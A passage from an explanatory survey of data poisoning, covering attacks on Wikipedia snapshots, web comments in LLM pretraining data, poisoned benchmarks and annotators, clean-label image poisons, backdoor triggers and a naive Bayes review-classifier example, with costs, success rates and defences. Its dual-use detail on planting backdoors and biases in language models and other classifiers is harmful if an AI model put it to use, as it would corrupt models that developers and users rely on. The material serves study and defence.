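where $N$ is the number of articles, $t_i$ is 1 if the edit to article $i$ comes before the copy and 0 if it comes after, and $r_i$ is the chance that an editor undoes it first. The researchers estimated these values from 18 months of public edit history, in which about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. With the best timing, $A$ came to 6.5% of English articles. In 35 other languages it ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Small editions tend to be more exposed because their snapshots take less time and run more regularly.

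The researchers calculated these figures without editing Wikipedia. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals, so nobody could realistically poison 6.5% of it. Someone targeting only a few dozen articles would have better odds, since they could try again at the next snapshot.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two remedies. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of them, given that editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections made in that time, which would catch about 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% after five minutes. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the encyclopedia, acknowledged the weakness. The foundation changed its snapshots in January 2026, but apparently for other reasons. Wikimedia Foundation's *Publish Dumps 2 to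 dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) describes the new export files as more stable and does not mention poisoning. Going from two snapshots a month to one gives an attacker fewer chances, but a monthly schedule is no harder to predict, and the file of current articles still comes from the old system.

### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia now makes up a very small part of the text that language models train on. It supplied over 75% of the words for BERT, an early language model, but only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open collection. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks at the rest of the web, particularly comment sections. The attacker controls only his own comment. The site's owner decides whether to accept it, and the attacker has no control over what the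 crawler and the developer do with the page.

They estimated the chance that a comment ends up in a training set as the product of three probabilities:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

The researchers found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3.

The 0.719 is the chance that a comment survives text extraction, in which a program strips out menus and page code and keeps the main text. To measure this, the researchers took saved copies of the pages and replaced real comments with short questions and answers, averaging about 37 words. The program kept 71.9% of them.

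The 0.055 is the chance that the page then gets through the Dolma 3 filters. Simple rules about length, repetition and symbols let through 28.8% of the pages. A check for English let through 40.4% of those, and a classifier that rates writing quality let through 47.1% of what was left. Multiplying the three rates gives 5.5%.

The result is about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction says 0.15%. To get $n$ comments into the training set, an attacker has to try about $n/p$ pages, where $p$ is the inclusion probability. An earlier experiment had planted a backdoor with 250 documents, and getting that many included would take

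$$\frac{250}{0.0013} \approx 190{,}000$$

attempts. At 0.15% it would take about 167,000.

Most of those attempts would be on pages that have no comments. An attacker who skips such pages has to post only about 6,300 comments ($250 / (0.719 \times 0.055)$). But in a larger count by Graf and colleagues, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, about 23%, let people post without an account. If only those are usable, the inclusion probability drops to 0.03%, and the attacker has to go through about 820,000 pages to find enough places to post.

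The estimate also leaves out some obstacles. Spam filters and moderators may remove the comment, and the crawler has to come back to the page after the attacker has posted. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that hidden protection against bots could make their figure too high. They posted only on their own test sites, to avoid harming real ones.

The filters judge each page as a whole, so a comment mostly shares the fate of the page it is on. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more than the poisoned ones. The researchers also had a language model rewrite comments over several rounds to get them past the filters, but this did not significantly improve their chances. (The comments that did get in were not harmless. In separate tests, small models trained on similar text came to favour the attacker's preferred company.)

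### Why advertisements failed

Advertisements do not appear to offer another way to get text into Common Crawl's archive, even though an advertiser can buy space on thousands of pages through an automated exchange without dealing with each site. A web page usually contains only an empty slot, which a script fills when a reader's browser opens the page, and Common Crawl saves pages without running their scripts. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in the archive. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders.

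They then opened 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run scripts. Most ad slots now filled, but 76% of them held a separate frame whose contents browsers hide from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it was either Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray program code, and no advertiser had written any of it. The study did not cover sponsored articles or advertisements that a site sells directly, which appear as ordinary text but are harder to place in large numbers.

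### What survives rewriting

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on four kinds of poison, with roughly 250 to 300 pages for each. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of the pages. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2%, and word-for-word repetitions in 1.0%. The fourth kind paired harmful answers with a meaningless trigger. The answers survived in 70% of pages but the trigger in only 6.7%, so rewriting removed most of the backdoors.

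Rewriting a passage drops whatever looks like noise, so it is a fair defence against nonsense triggers. It is a poor defence against propaganda because it keeps the passage's meaning. If a developer rewrote every page, the chance of a false claim getting in would fall from 0.13% to about 0.09%, and an attacker would need nearly 300,000 attempts instead of 190,000.

A backdoor can also survive paraphrasing if its trigger is part of the text's meaning. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, had three language models paraphrase poisoned exam questions. Paraphrasing removed rare-word triggers every time and invisible-character triggers nearly every time. A topic used as the trigger, in this case AI, survived in over 99% of the questions.

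### Developers whose filters are secret

Anyone can download and run Dolma 3's filters, which is unusual. The developers of most leading models don't publish their filters and may use their own crawlers, so outsiders can't calculate $p$ for those models. An attacker would have to try 1.9 million pages if a company's filters let through a tenth as many comments as Dolma 3's, but only 95,000 if they let through twice as many. Poisoning through comments doesn't work at all if the company deletes comment sections before training.

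The 0.13% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit for a closed model. But ordinary filters, which are built to remove badly written pages, don't stop a well-written comment on a decent page, and this is true for closed models too. Secrecy makes an attack harder, because attackers can't test their comments against the filters beforehand and may have to wait for the finished model to learn whether any got through. It also leaves customers to rely on the company's own account of how well it filters.

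### Ready-made datasets and code

An attacker can also publish a whole dataset for developers to download. He controls every example and label, but he has to persuade somebody to use the dataset. Wu and colleagues looked at doing this with data that raises a model's score on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on a poisoned dataset to rate the mood of tweets. Ten per cent of the examples were tweets about AI falsely labelled "negative". Training raised the model's accuracy on the untouched benchmark from 56% to 74%, and the model then rated 99.7% of new tweets about AI as negative. Across three tasks and two models, datasets of this kind raised scores by 2 to 37 percentage points, and the backdoor worked at least 92% of the time.

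The comparison makes the attacker's dataset look somewhat better than it is. On two of the three tasks, the baseline was a model with no extra training for the task, so a clean dataset would probably have raised the score too. The results show that a poisoned dataset can still be useful, but not that developers would choose it over a rival. Wu and colleagues did not measure adoption, which also depends on price and who offers the data.

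The researchers also considered benchmarks with poisoned test questions. Developers are supposed to keep test questions out of training, but some get in by accident, and critics have accused some companies of putting them in on purpose. In the experiments, a model trained on poisoned test questions learned the backdoor along with the answers. The attack still worked at least 90% of the time after another model rewrote the questions and the researchers removed close copies of the originals.

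Attackers can also put corrupted samples in public code repositories, which anyone can create and which models that write code learn from. Carlini and colleagues cite research from 2021 on poisoning programs that complete code. An attacker controls the files in his own project, but if nobody uses it, it may never be collected. In a popular project, other programmers may notice a strange change.

### Annotators and insiders

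Developers also pay people to label examples or to say which of two answers is better. To corrupt this data, an attacker would have to get hired as an annotator or bribe one. He could then choose the labels but usually not the text being labeled. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison, an attack in which an annotator deliberately ranks the harmful answer higher. An employer can make this harder by giving the same pair of answers to several people and checking where they disagree.

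Poisoning may also have less effect when models learn from preferences rather than from answers to imitate. When Wu and colleagues trained models on pairs of better and worse answers, the backdoor worked at most 30% of the time. The models had learned to prefer the bad answers, but often did not produce them in response to new questions.

Company insiders and dataset maintainers face the fewest technical obstacles, because they can change the examples, the labels and the checksums meant to protect them. An insider who controls the training process may not need bad data, because feeding a model clean examples in a carefully chosen order can also damage it or plant a backdoor. Carlini and colleagues say that their defences assume honest maintainers. They suggest a public log of every entry and its checksum, which would stop a maintainer from quietly giving one customer a different version from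 everyone else. The log would not protect against data that was already bad when it was entered, so a company has to rely on ordinary precautions for that, such as limiting who can change the data, requiring a second person's approval and recording every change.

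## How are poisoned samples made?

The most direct way to make a model misclassify one input is to put that input into the training set with the wrong label. A smuggler who wants a luggage scanner to pass his suitcase would add a picture of the suitcase labelled "safe". Training would probably make the model classify the suitcase as safe. But the smuggler has to control the label, and anyone who looks at the picture can see the label is wrong. With more refined methods, attackers try to get the same result from examples that look legitimate, which takes more computation and usually more knowledge of the model.

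### Changing the labels

Random label flipping requires no knowledge of the model, but the resulting errors push the model in different directions and partly cancel out.

Choosing carefully which labels to flip does more damage. With 200 training examples and ten labels to flip, there are more than 20 quadrillion possible choices, far too many to try. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (Qiu, 2022) describes a shortcut that Paudice and colleagues devised for simple linear classifiers. The attacker finds the single flip that would most increase the loss on a separate set of examples, makes it, and repeats the search among the remaining labels. Ten flips take 1,955 trials. The ten may not be the most damaging set, because some flips do more damage together than their separate effects suggest. The attacker needs the training data and must know what type of model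 the victim uses.

Label flipping can also be targeted. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), the attacker changed 48 labels, 0.5% of the training examples, to make a classifier mistake trucks for cars. The attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, was 95.7%, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect this attack because trucks make up only about 3% of the examples, so misclassifying every truck would lower it by at most about 3 percentage points.

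The result is still surprisingly strong. If trucks were 3% of the training set, about five in six of them kept their correct labels. A loss of nearly 3 points should also have noticeably lowered the average, unless ordinary variation between training runs hid the drop. Someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the figure.

### Two nested problems

In general, the attacker wants to find the poison that leads to the most useful mistakes after training. With $D$ for the clean data, $P$ for the poison and $\theta$ for the model's parameters, the problem is

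$$\min_{P}\; L_{\text{attack}}\big(\theta^*(P)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(P)=\arg\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{train}}(D\cup P,\ \theta)$$

The right-hand part is ordinary training, which finds $\theta^*(P)$, the parameters with the lowest training loss on the clean data and the poison together. The left-hand part is the attacker's loss, which measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. In a targeted attack, this is the loss on the target with the attacker's chosen label. In an indiscriminate attack, it is the ordinary test loss with a minus sign, so that lowering it makes the model worse. The attacker must also keep $P$ within limits, such as a maximum number of samples or a maximum change to each picture.

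Mathematicians call this bilevel optimisation, because one minimisation contains another. The poison affects the attacker's loss only through the trained parameters, so in principle they have to train a model to see the effect of any change to the poison.

An attacker can easily calculate how changing the poisoned samples affects a spam classifier with a single threshold, because a formula gives the threshold. If the attacker adds ten messages to the 100 harmless ones, raising the count in each by one moves the threshold by 10/220, or about 0.045. A neural network has no such formula, so the attacker would have to retrain it to test each change. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so testing a small change to each would take over 3,000 training runs, just to improve one photograph by one step.

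Calculus can replace the trial runs, but it still takes a lot of computation. One exact method traces the poison's effect back through every step of training, which is impractical for large networks. The other, described in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026), requires solving systems of equations that involve second derivatives. These measure how the slope of the loss for one parameter changes when another parameter changes, and a model with ten million parameters has 100 trillion of them. Researchers are still looking for approximations that need less computation. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) uses the poisoning of a digit classifier as a test problem for comparing them.

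### One bad digit

Some older models have a much simpler inner problem. In its basic form, a support vector machine separates two classes with a straight boundary, chosen to leave a wide margin on either side. The boundary's position depends only on the training points that lie on the edges of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary.

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) calculated how the boundary shifts when a poisoned point moves slightly, without retraining the model. They used the equations that hold when the boundary is in the best place. For example, a point on the edge of the margin has to stay exactly on the edge. The boundary must shift in a way that keeps these equations true, so solving them gives the shift. The attacker calculates which direction of movement raises the error most, moves the point a little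 that way, updates the boundary and repeats. The steps have to be tiny because the equations change whenever a different set of points ends up on the edge.

They tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by training classifiers to tell two digits apart, such as 7 and 1. Each classifier was trained on 100 images plus one added by the attacker. In the 7-and-1 test, the added image was a 7 labelled as a 1. The attack changed its pixels, straightening the lower part of the 7 until the digit looked partly like a 1. In the runs they presented, a single added image raised the test error from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. A mislabelled digit with unaltered pixels raised the error much less.

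Those runs make the attack look more effective than it typically was. Each was the best of five attempts from different starting points, according to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), a later account of the same experiment. Without that selection, the attacker needed to control 4% to 6% of the training data to reach the same error. The training set was also very small, so one image had an unusually large influence.

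The attacker must know the learning method and the training data, or have similar data. He must also choose the label of his point. Qiu's survey lists this as a clean-label attack, but Biggio and colleagues call the need to control the label an important practical limitation. The method is also slow because it makes points one at a time. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) reports that it was extremely slow on a training set of 13,007 digits, so the researchers made fewer points and used many copies of each.

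### Correct labels and hidden features

An attacker who doesn't control a training set's labels can still poison it by exploiting the difference between what people see in a picture and what an image network computes from it. The network's early layers turn the pixels into a list of numbers called features, and its last layer separates the classes with a straight boundary in the space of those features. Two pictures that look quite different to a person can have nearly the same features.

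Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used this to create what they call feature collisions. The attacker picks a target picture $t$, say of a fish, which he wants the model to call a dog. He also picks a harmless base picture $b$ of a real dog, and looks for a poisoned picture $x$ that minimises

$$\|f(x)-f(t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

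where $f$ gives the network's features. The first term is the squared distance between the features of the poison and those of the fish. The second is the squared distance between the pixels of the poison and those of the dog, and $\beta$ sets how much that counts. The computer starts from the dog and alternates between a step that brings the features closer to the fish and a step that pulls the pixels back towards the dog. The result looks like a dog, so an honest annotator labels it "dog".

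Before retraining, the network would classify this picture as a fish, because its features lie among those of fish. Training on the label "dog" moves the boundary until the poison is on the dog side. The target fish has almost the same features as the poison, so the boundary usually moves past the target too, and the model classifies the unaltered fish as a dog. The target is not in the training set, so training does not correct this error.

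The attack works best when the victim downloads a trained network and retrains only its last layer on new pictures. Companies often do this when they have little data. The attacker can download the same network and calculate exactly the features the victim will use, without knowing the victim's training data. Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on a classifier of dogs and fish with 1,800 training pictures. It succeeded on all 1,099 targets they tried, using one poisoned picture for each, and average accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%.

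The paper warns that a perfect score is unusual. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights for 1,801 pictures, enough to fit every example, however odd. With more data or fewer weights, training might leave the poisoned picture on the wrong side of the boundary.

The attack is much weaker if the victim retrains all the layers, because training can then change the features themselves. In a test with frogs and aeroplanes, changes in the early layers moved a single poisoned frog back among the other frogs and left the target aeroplane where it was. To keep the poisons and the target together, the attacker had to make many poisons from different base pictures and lay a faint copy of the target, at 30% opacity, over each. Fifty such pictures succeeded about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the base pictures were dogs. In these tests, training moved the features of the target and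 the poisons across the last layer's boundary, while the boundary itself hardly moved.

Even that network began with pretrained weights. If the victim trains a network from random weights, it may never develop the features that the attacker used to design the poison, so a feature collision in the attacker's network may not occur in the victim's.

*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) tries to get around this by designing poisons against several networks at once and not requiring an exact collision. The attack, called convex polytope, surrounds the target with poisons so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs. A straight boundary can't have all the poisons on one side and their weighted average on the other. If the model learns the poisons' labels, it must misclassify the target too, provided that the target still lies among the poisons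 in the victim's feature space. A later version, bullseye polytope, tries to keep the target near the centre of the poisons, which leaves more room for error.

People are bad at spotting poisoned images that have altered pixels but correct labels. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected examples of 16 attacks and missed over 86% of these poisons, which is close to chance. But some attacks that researchers call clean-label distort images so visibly that the term hardly fits. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, re-created the original feature-collision attack and found that it made one picture of a cat unrecognisable.

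### Imitating a mislabelled example

An attack on a model trained from scratch can't rely on fixed features, so it has to influence training itself. This requires approximating the inner problem, which takes a lot of computation to solve. MetaPoison (Huang et al., 2020) does this by "unrolling" a few steps of training. The attacker runs a couple of gradient-descent steps on the poisoned data, calculates how each pixel affected the outcome, and changes the pixels accordingly. Because a few steps poorly approximate a whole training run, the attacker averages the results over 24 models at different stages of training.

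MetaPoison was the first clean-label attack to work on networks trained from scratch on the CIFAR-10 photographs. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the attack takes as much computation as roughly 8,900 complete passes through the training data. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million pictures, it would take more than 500 days on a graphics processor like the one used in that paper.

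Geiping and colleagues found a method that needs less computation, called gradient matching. It starts from the crude attack with the mislabelled suitcase. If that picture were in the training set, it would push the parameters in a certain direction at every step of gradient descent. The attacker can't insert it, but he can alter correctly labelled pictures so that they push the parameters in nearly the same direction.

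He takes a model already trained on clean data and keeps its parameters fixed. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss on the target with the false label, and $g_P$ the combined gradient of the poisoned pictures with their own correct labels. The attack changes the pixels, within a strict limit, to minimise

$$1-\frac{g_t\cdot g_P}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_P\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so the whole expression is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. In a model with two parameters, $g_t$ might be (3, 4) and $g_P$ (4, 3), which gives a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96. A small training step on the poison then lowers the loss on the false label by 96% as much as a step of the same length on the mislabelled picture itself.

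Geiping and colleagues proved that the attacker's loss keeps falling during training if the two directions stay close enough and the steps are small enough. However, the attacker can match the directions at only one set of parameters, and the victim's model passes through many others. In their experiments, the average cosine between the directions stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data but was negative on clean data, which means ordinary training worked against the false label.

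The attacker needs to know the design of the victim's model, but not its random starting weights or the order of the training examples. He needs only the pictures he alters, not the rest of the training set. Most developers randomly shift, crop and mirror pictures during training, which makes the poison less effective. In one test this cut the success rate from 100% to 32.5%, but it rose to 91.25% when the attacker applied similar random changes while designing the poison.

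Poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10 succeeded 90% of the time against ResNet-18, a common image network, trained from scratch. Under the same conditions, feature collision managed 1.25%, bullseye polytope 3.75% and MetaPoison 42.5%. On ImageNet, altering 0.05% of the pictures, or around 600, was enough for an 80% success rate. No pixel value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and making the poison took less than four hours on a graphics processor. Each of these percentages comes from only ten combinations of target and poison, tested on eight models each. (Gradients suit pictures because a pixel value can change slightly. A word can't, so gradient-crafted text needs additional methods.)

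Success rates also vary widely between targets, which averages don't show. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, used gradient matching to try to make models misclassify 100 pictures of aeroplanes as each of the nine other CIFAR-10 classes, again with 1% of the data poisoned. The average success rate was 79%. Of the 900 attacks, 59% worked in every trial, but 17% worked in less than 40% of trials.

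The easy targets are mostly pictures that are hard for a clean model to classify. Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean models and recorded how often they classified each test picture correctly during training. The attack worked 47% of the time on aeroplanes that were nearly always classified correctly, and 94% of the time on those that seldom were. The gap can widen when there is less poison. For pictures of dogs, the success rate was above 95% in both groups at a poison rate of 1%, but at 0.1% it fell to 26% for the pictures nearly always classified correctly and 66% for the others. The measure failed on a dataset with 200 classes and only 500 pictures in each, perhaps because the models had not learned those classes well.

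An attacker who can choose among many targets will do better than the average suggests, while one who must get a particular suitcase through may do much worse. The attacker also needs to know exactly what the target image will look like. Just mirroring that image reduced the success rate of feature collision to 7% in tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues.

### Why backdoors are easy to learn

Backdoors solve the problem of the exact picture, because the trigger works on any input that the attacker is able to alter.

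The spam classifier with one threshold could not hold a backdoor, but one extra input would change that. Let $c$ be the number of suspicious phrases in a message, and let $s$ be 1 if the message contains some odd phrase that the attacker has chosen and 0 if it doesn't. The classifier now calculates

$$\text{spam score}=w\,c+u\,s-h$$

and labels a message as spam if the score is above zero. Training adjusts $w$, $u$ and $h$. The attacker adds spam messages that contain the odd phrase and carry the label "harmless".

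In ordinary messages $s$ is 0, so $u$ doesn't affect their scores and training on them doesn't change it. Every poisoned message pushes $u$ down, so training lowers it until the odd phrase outweighs the suspicious ones. After that, the poisoned messages produce little loss and barely change $w$ and $h$. Spam with the odd phrase now gets through, and the filter treats all other mail almost as before.

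A neural network's layers can learn a feature that detects the trigger, even though no input is reserved for it. The feature is easy to learn because the trigger looks much the same each time and always comes with the same label, while the rest of the picture varies. Accuracy on clean test data stays high because clean inputs lack the trigger. The same mechanism works for a sticker on a traffic sign or a rare phrase in a language model's pretraining text.

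Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* that an attacker may not need to know anything about the model or its training data. They attacked face-recognition models trained on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. To let one person pass as another, they added five copies of a photograph of his face to the training data, each with slight random noise and labeled with the other person's name. The model made the intended mistake every time in all ten experiments.

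One attack on a face recognition model used a pair of glasses as the trigger, so that anyone wearing them could pass as a chosen person. The poisoned samples were photographs of various people with the glasses digitally added, all labelled with the chosen person's name. With 57 of these samples, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time. The poisoned model's accuracy on normal faces stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% for a clean model, and a different pair of glasses never triggered the backdoor.

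The dataset has an average of about 470 images per person, so the 57 photographs would be roughly one in nine of the images with the chosen person's name, though they are less than 0.01% of all the training images. The larger figure is the better measure of the attack's size, because a backdoor competes mainly with the honest examples of the label it uses. A curator who looked through that person's pictures would also have a fair chance of finding the poison.

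An attacker can make the trigger faint in the training data and stronger when using it later. Chen and colleagues mixed a pattern of random noise into 115 training photographs at 20% strength, where people could hardly see it. The backdoor later worked 54% of the time when the pattern was at 20% strength and 97% when it was at 50%.

Some triggers are much harder to learn than others. With the trigger at 20% strength, 57 photographs with purple sunglasses created a backdoor that worked over 90% of the time, while the same number with large black-framed glasses created one that worked 7.25% of the time. The black frames needed about ten times as many photographs, probably because they cover less of the face.

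The researchers also photographed five friends wearing real glasses. For each test, they left one friend's photos out of the poisoned images and checked whether that person could use the backdoor. With real sunglasses and 40 poisoned images, the backdoor worked every time for two of the five, but for the other three it sometimes failed even with 200 images.

These attacks depend on false labels, since they put one person's name on other people's faces. Chen and colleagues considered an attacker who works on the team that collects the data. A clean-label backdoor, which uses correctly labeled samples, is harder to plant, as Kirci and Gursoy (2025) explain in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*. If the attacker adds a trigger to a harmless tweet correctly labeled "harmless", the model can predict the label from the tweet's original words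 with little reliance on the trigger.

Attackers have two main ways around this. They can alter the pixels to make the picture's original content harder for a model to recognise, then add the trigger as a more reliable clue. Or they can use a feature collision, altering a clean picture until its features match those of a picture with the trigger, so that the trigger itself never appears in the training set. Both methods require a model to calculate the changes. *Checkerboard* (2026) avoids this by deriving a fixed chequered pattern from a formula and a general assumption about natural images. A fixed pattern is simpler to use, but the model may still learn from the picture's original content instead.

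### When the attacker doesn't know the model

Most of these success rates come from tests in which the attacker knew the model's design, and often its weights. Schwarzschild and colleagues compared the methods more fairly, giving each the same data and the same limit of 8 on the change to any pixel value. The table gives success rates for CIFAR-10. The second column shows how four of the methods did when the researchers re-created the original tests.

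| Method | Original test, re-created | Last layer trained, known model | Last layer trained, unknown model | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | – | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | – | – | – | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor with a visible trigger | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1% |
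| Clean-label backdoor with a hidden trigger | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

When only the last layer was trained, the attacker could poison 25 of 2,500 pictures, and no method succeeded more than 10% of the time against an unknown model. Bullseye polytope's success rate fell the most, from 85% against a known model to 8.5% against an unknown one. On a second dataset, it fell from 100% to 10.5%. When the victims trained from scratch on all 50,000 pictures, with 500 of them poisoned, only gradient matching succeeded more than 3% of the time. The from-scratch success rates are averages over three network designs, one of which the attacker knew.

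The original tests had also been easier for attackers in other ways. Random cropping and mirroring during training reduced the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 51% and that of convex polytope from 88% to 19%. At a fixed poison rate of 1%, some attacks became stronger as the dataset grew and others became weaker, so a percentage alone is a poor way to compare experiments.

Geiping and colleagues ran gradient matching on the same benchmark and reported results for each model design separately. Poison made with ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time against ResNet-18 and 36% against MobileNet-V2, which has a similar design, but only 8% against the older and rather different VGG11. They then made poison against two models of each type together. This raised the success rate to 35% for VGG11, 49% for ResNet-18 and 38% for MobileNet-V2. The attacker no longer had to know which of the three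 designs the victim would use, but because the poison was made against all three, these results don't show how well it would work on a fourth.

The researchers also tested the attack on a commercial Google image-classification service whose model design they did not know. They uploaded a version of ImageNet with 0.1% of the images poisoned and allowed larger pixel changes than before. The attacker's label was among the model's five most likely answers in all five runs, but it was the top answer in only one. The test shows that the poison can have some effect on an unknown model, but with only one target, it gives little evidence of how often the attack would succeed.

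The backdoors in the table did poorly, although Chen and colleagues had succeeded without knowing the model. The difference is probably due mainly to the labels. A false label forces a model of any design to rely on the trigger, whereas an attacker who must keep the labels correct has to fit the poison to a particular model. The percentages from the two studies aren't directly comparable, because the studies also used different data and triggers, and the benchmark allowed only a small patch.

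Recent work on image classifiers has not made it easy to create poison that works across different models. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, still lists this as a goal for future research. Xu and colleagues say that attacks designed on substitute models suffer a "severe performance drop", but they rely on the 2020 benchmark for this claim. In their own tests, they gave the attacker full knowledge of the model.

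Poisoned text for language models may work regardless of which model wrote it and which model trains on it. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report this result in *Phantom Transfer*. They adapted an effect called subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's text, even if the text seems to have nothing to do with the trait. They also used their poison to plant backdoors that respond to a password.

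## How could a classifier of reviews be poisoned?

A review aggregator collects reviews from many shops and tells its readers what people think of each product. It might train one classifier to score reviews as positive or negative and another to flag reviews that look fake. Star ratings are convenient labels for the sentiment classifier because every reviewer already supplies one. But this also lets an attacker who writes a false review choose its label.

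False reviews can do harm even when no model is trained on them. If ten honest buyers give a kettle two stars each and its manufacturer adds 50 five-star reviews, the average rises from 2 to 4.5. *Misinformation and Mistrust*, a study of fake reviews on Amazon, distinguishes two effects on a market: fake reviews mislead shoppers about the product, and they make shoppers trust ratings less in general. Deleting the false reviews at least returns the average to 2 immediately.

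The false reviews become data poisoning only when the aggregator trains its classifier on them. The harm is then different, because the classifier may misread honest reviews, including complaints that customers write months later. Deleting the false reviews doesn't fix this until the aggregator retrains the classifier.

A seller who posts fake reviews only to impress shoppers can poison a classifier without meaning to. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) cites a UK government study which found that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms was probably fake, and that most of the fakes were positive. A classifier trained on reviews from such sites has probably already learned from some fakes.

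### Fifty reviews that name a kettle

A naive Bayes classifier, a close relative of the early spam filters, shows how this works. It counts how many positive and how many negative training reviews contain each word. To score a new review, it starts with the ratio of positive to negative reviews in the training set and multiplies it by a factor for each word:

$$\frac{\text{share of positive reviews containing the word}}{\text{share of negative reviews containing the word}}$$

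The result is the odds that the review is positive. The method is "naive" because it treats every word as a separate clue. Most versions use add-one smoothing, which adds one to each count (and two to each total) so that a word missing from one class doesn't produce a zero.

Suppose the training set has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, and ten of each name a certain kettle. The factor for the name is 11/1,002 divided by 11/1,002, which is 1, so the name has no effect on the score. The manufacturer now adds 50 reviews that name the kettle and carry a positive label. Whenever the name appears, the odds of "positive" are higher than before by a factor of

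$$\frac{1050}{1000}\times\frac{61/1052}{11/1002}\approx 5.5$$

An honest review that the clean classifier scored at 4 to 1 negative now scores about 1.4 to 1 positive, or a 58% chance of being positive. One that was 10 to 1 negative is still classified as negative, with a 36% chance of being positive. The poisoned classifier therefore mistakes mild complaints about the kettle for praise, but still labels furious ones as negative.

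The false reviews hardly change how the classifier scores reviews that don't name the kettle. The extra reviews raise the starting ratio by 5%, but in versions that also count missing words as evidence, the absence of the name becomes a slight sign of a negative review, and the two effects cancel almost exactly. This assumes that the other words in the false reviews appear about as often as they do in honest positive reviews. If all 50 false reviews also contained the word "rattles", the classifier would count that word as evidence of a positive review for any appliance.

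The calculation simplifies. If $m$ honest reviews of each kind name the product, $k$ poisoned ones multiply the odds by almost exactly

$$\frac{m+1+k}{m+1}$$

The effect does not depend on the size of the training set. If only ten honest reviews of each kind mention this kettle, fifty false reviews would raise its odds as much in a set of two million reviews, where they are 0.0025% of the data, as in a set of 2,000, where they are 2.4%. A product mentioned in 100 honest reviews of each kind would be much safer, because the same fifty false reviews would multiply its odds by only 1.5. For a product that nobody has reviewed yet, they would multiply the odds by 51.

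In a naive Bayes classifier, 50 enthusiastic reviews that mention a name and have labels that look correct raise the factor for that name as much as 50 complaints that mention it and are falsely labelled positive. This is less true of most newer classifiers, which can learn to predict the label from words like "excellent" and ignore the name. Clean-label backdoors face the same obstacle.

### Making the whole classifier worse

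Before training a classifier, companies remove duplicates and odd characters, assign labels, and turn each review into a list of features, such as which words it contains. Newell, Potharaju and colleagues (2014), in *On the Practicality of Integrity Attacks on Document-Level Sentiment Analysis*, pointed out that earlier research had skipped these steps by using synthetic or already processed data modelled on spam, network intrusions or handwritten digits. They designed attacks for a victim who follows these steps, and demonstrated them on two Twitter datasets and one Android dataset. They had to change the existing attack methods to make them work in this setting.

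Poisoning text is difficult partly because a review must contain a whole number of each word, while an optimiser may calculate that the best poison contains 0.4 of the word "banana". Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, computed the best fractional answer and rounded it at random to whole words. They attacked a support vector machine that sorted 25,000 film reviews from the website IMDB into positive and negative by their words alone. They repeatedly searched for the example that the current model would get most wrong, then updated the model as if it had trained on that example.

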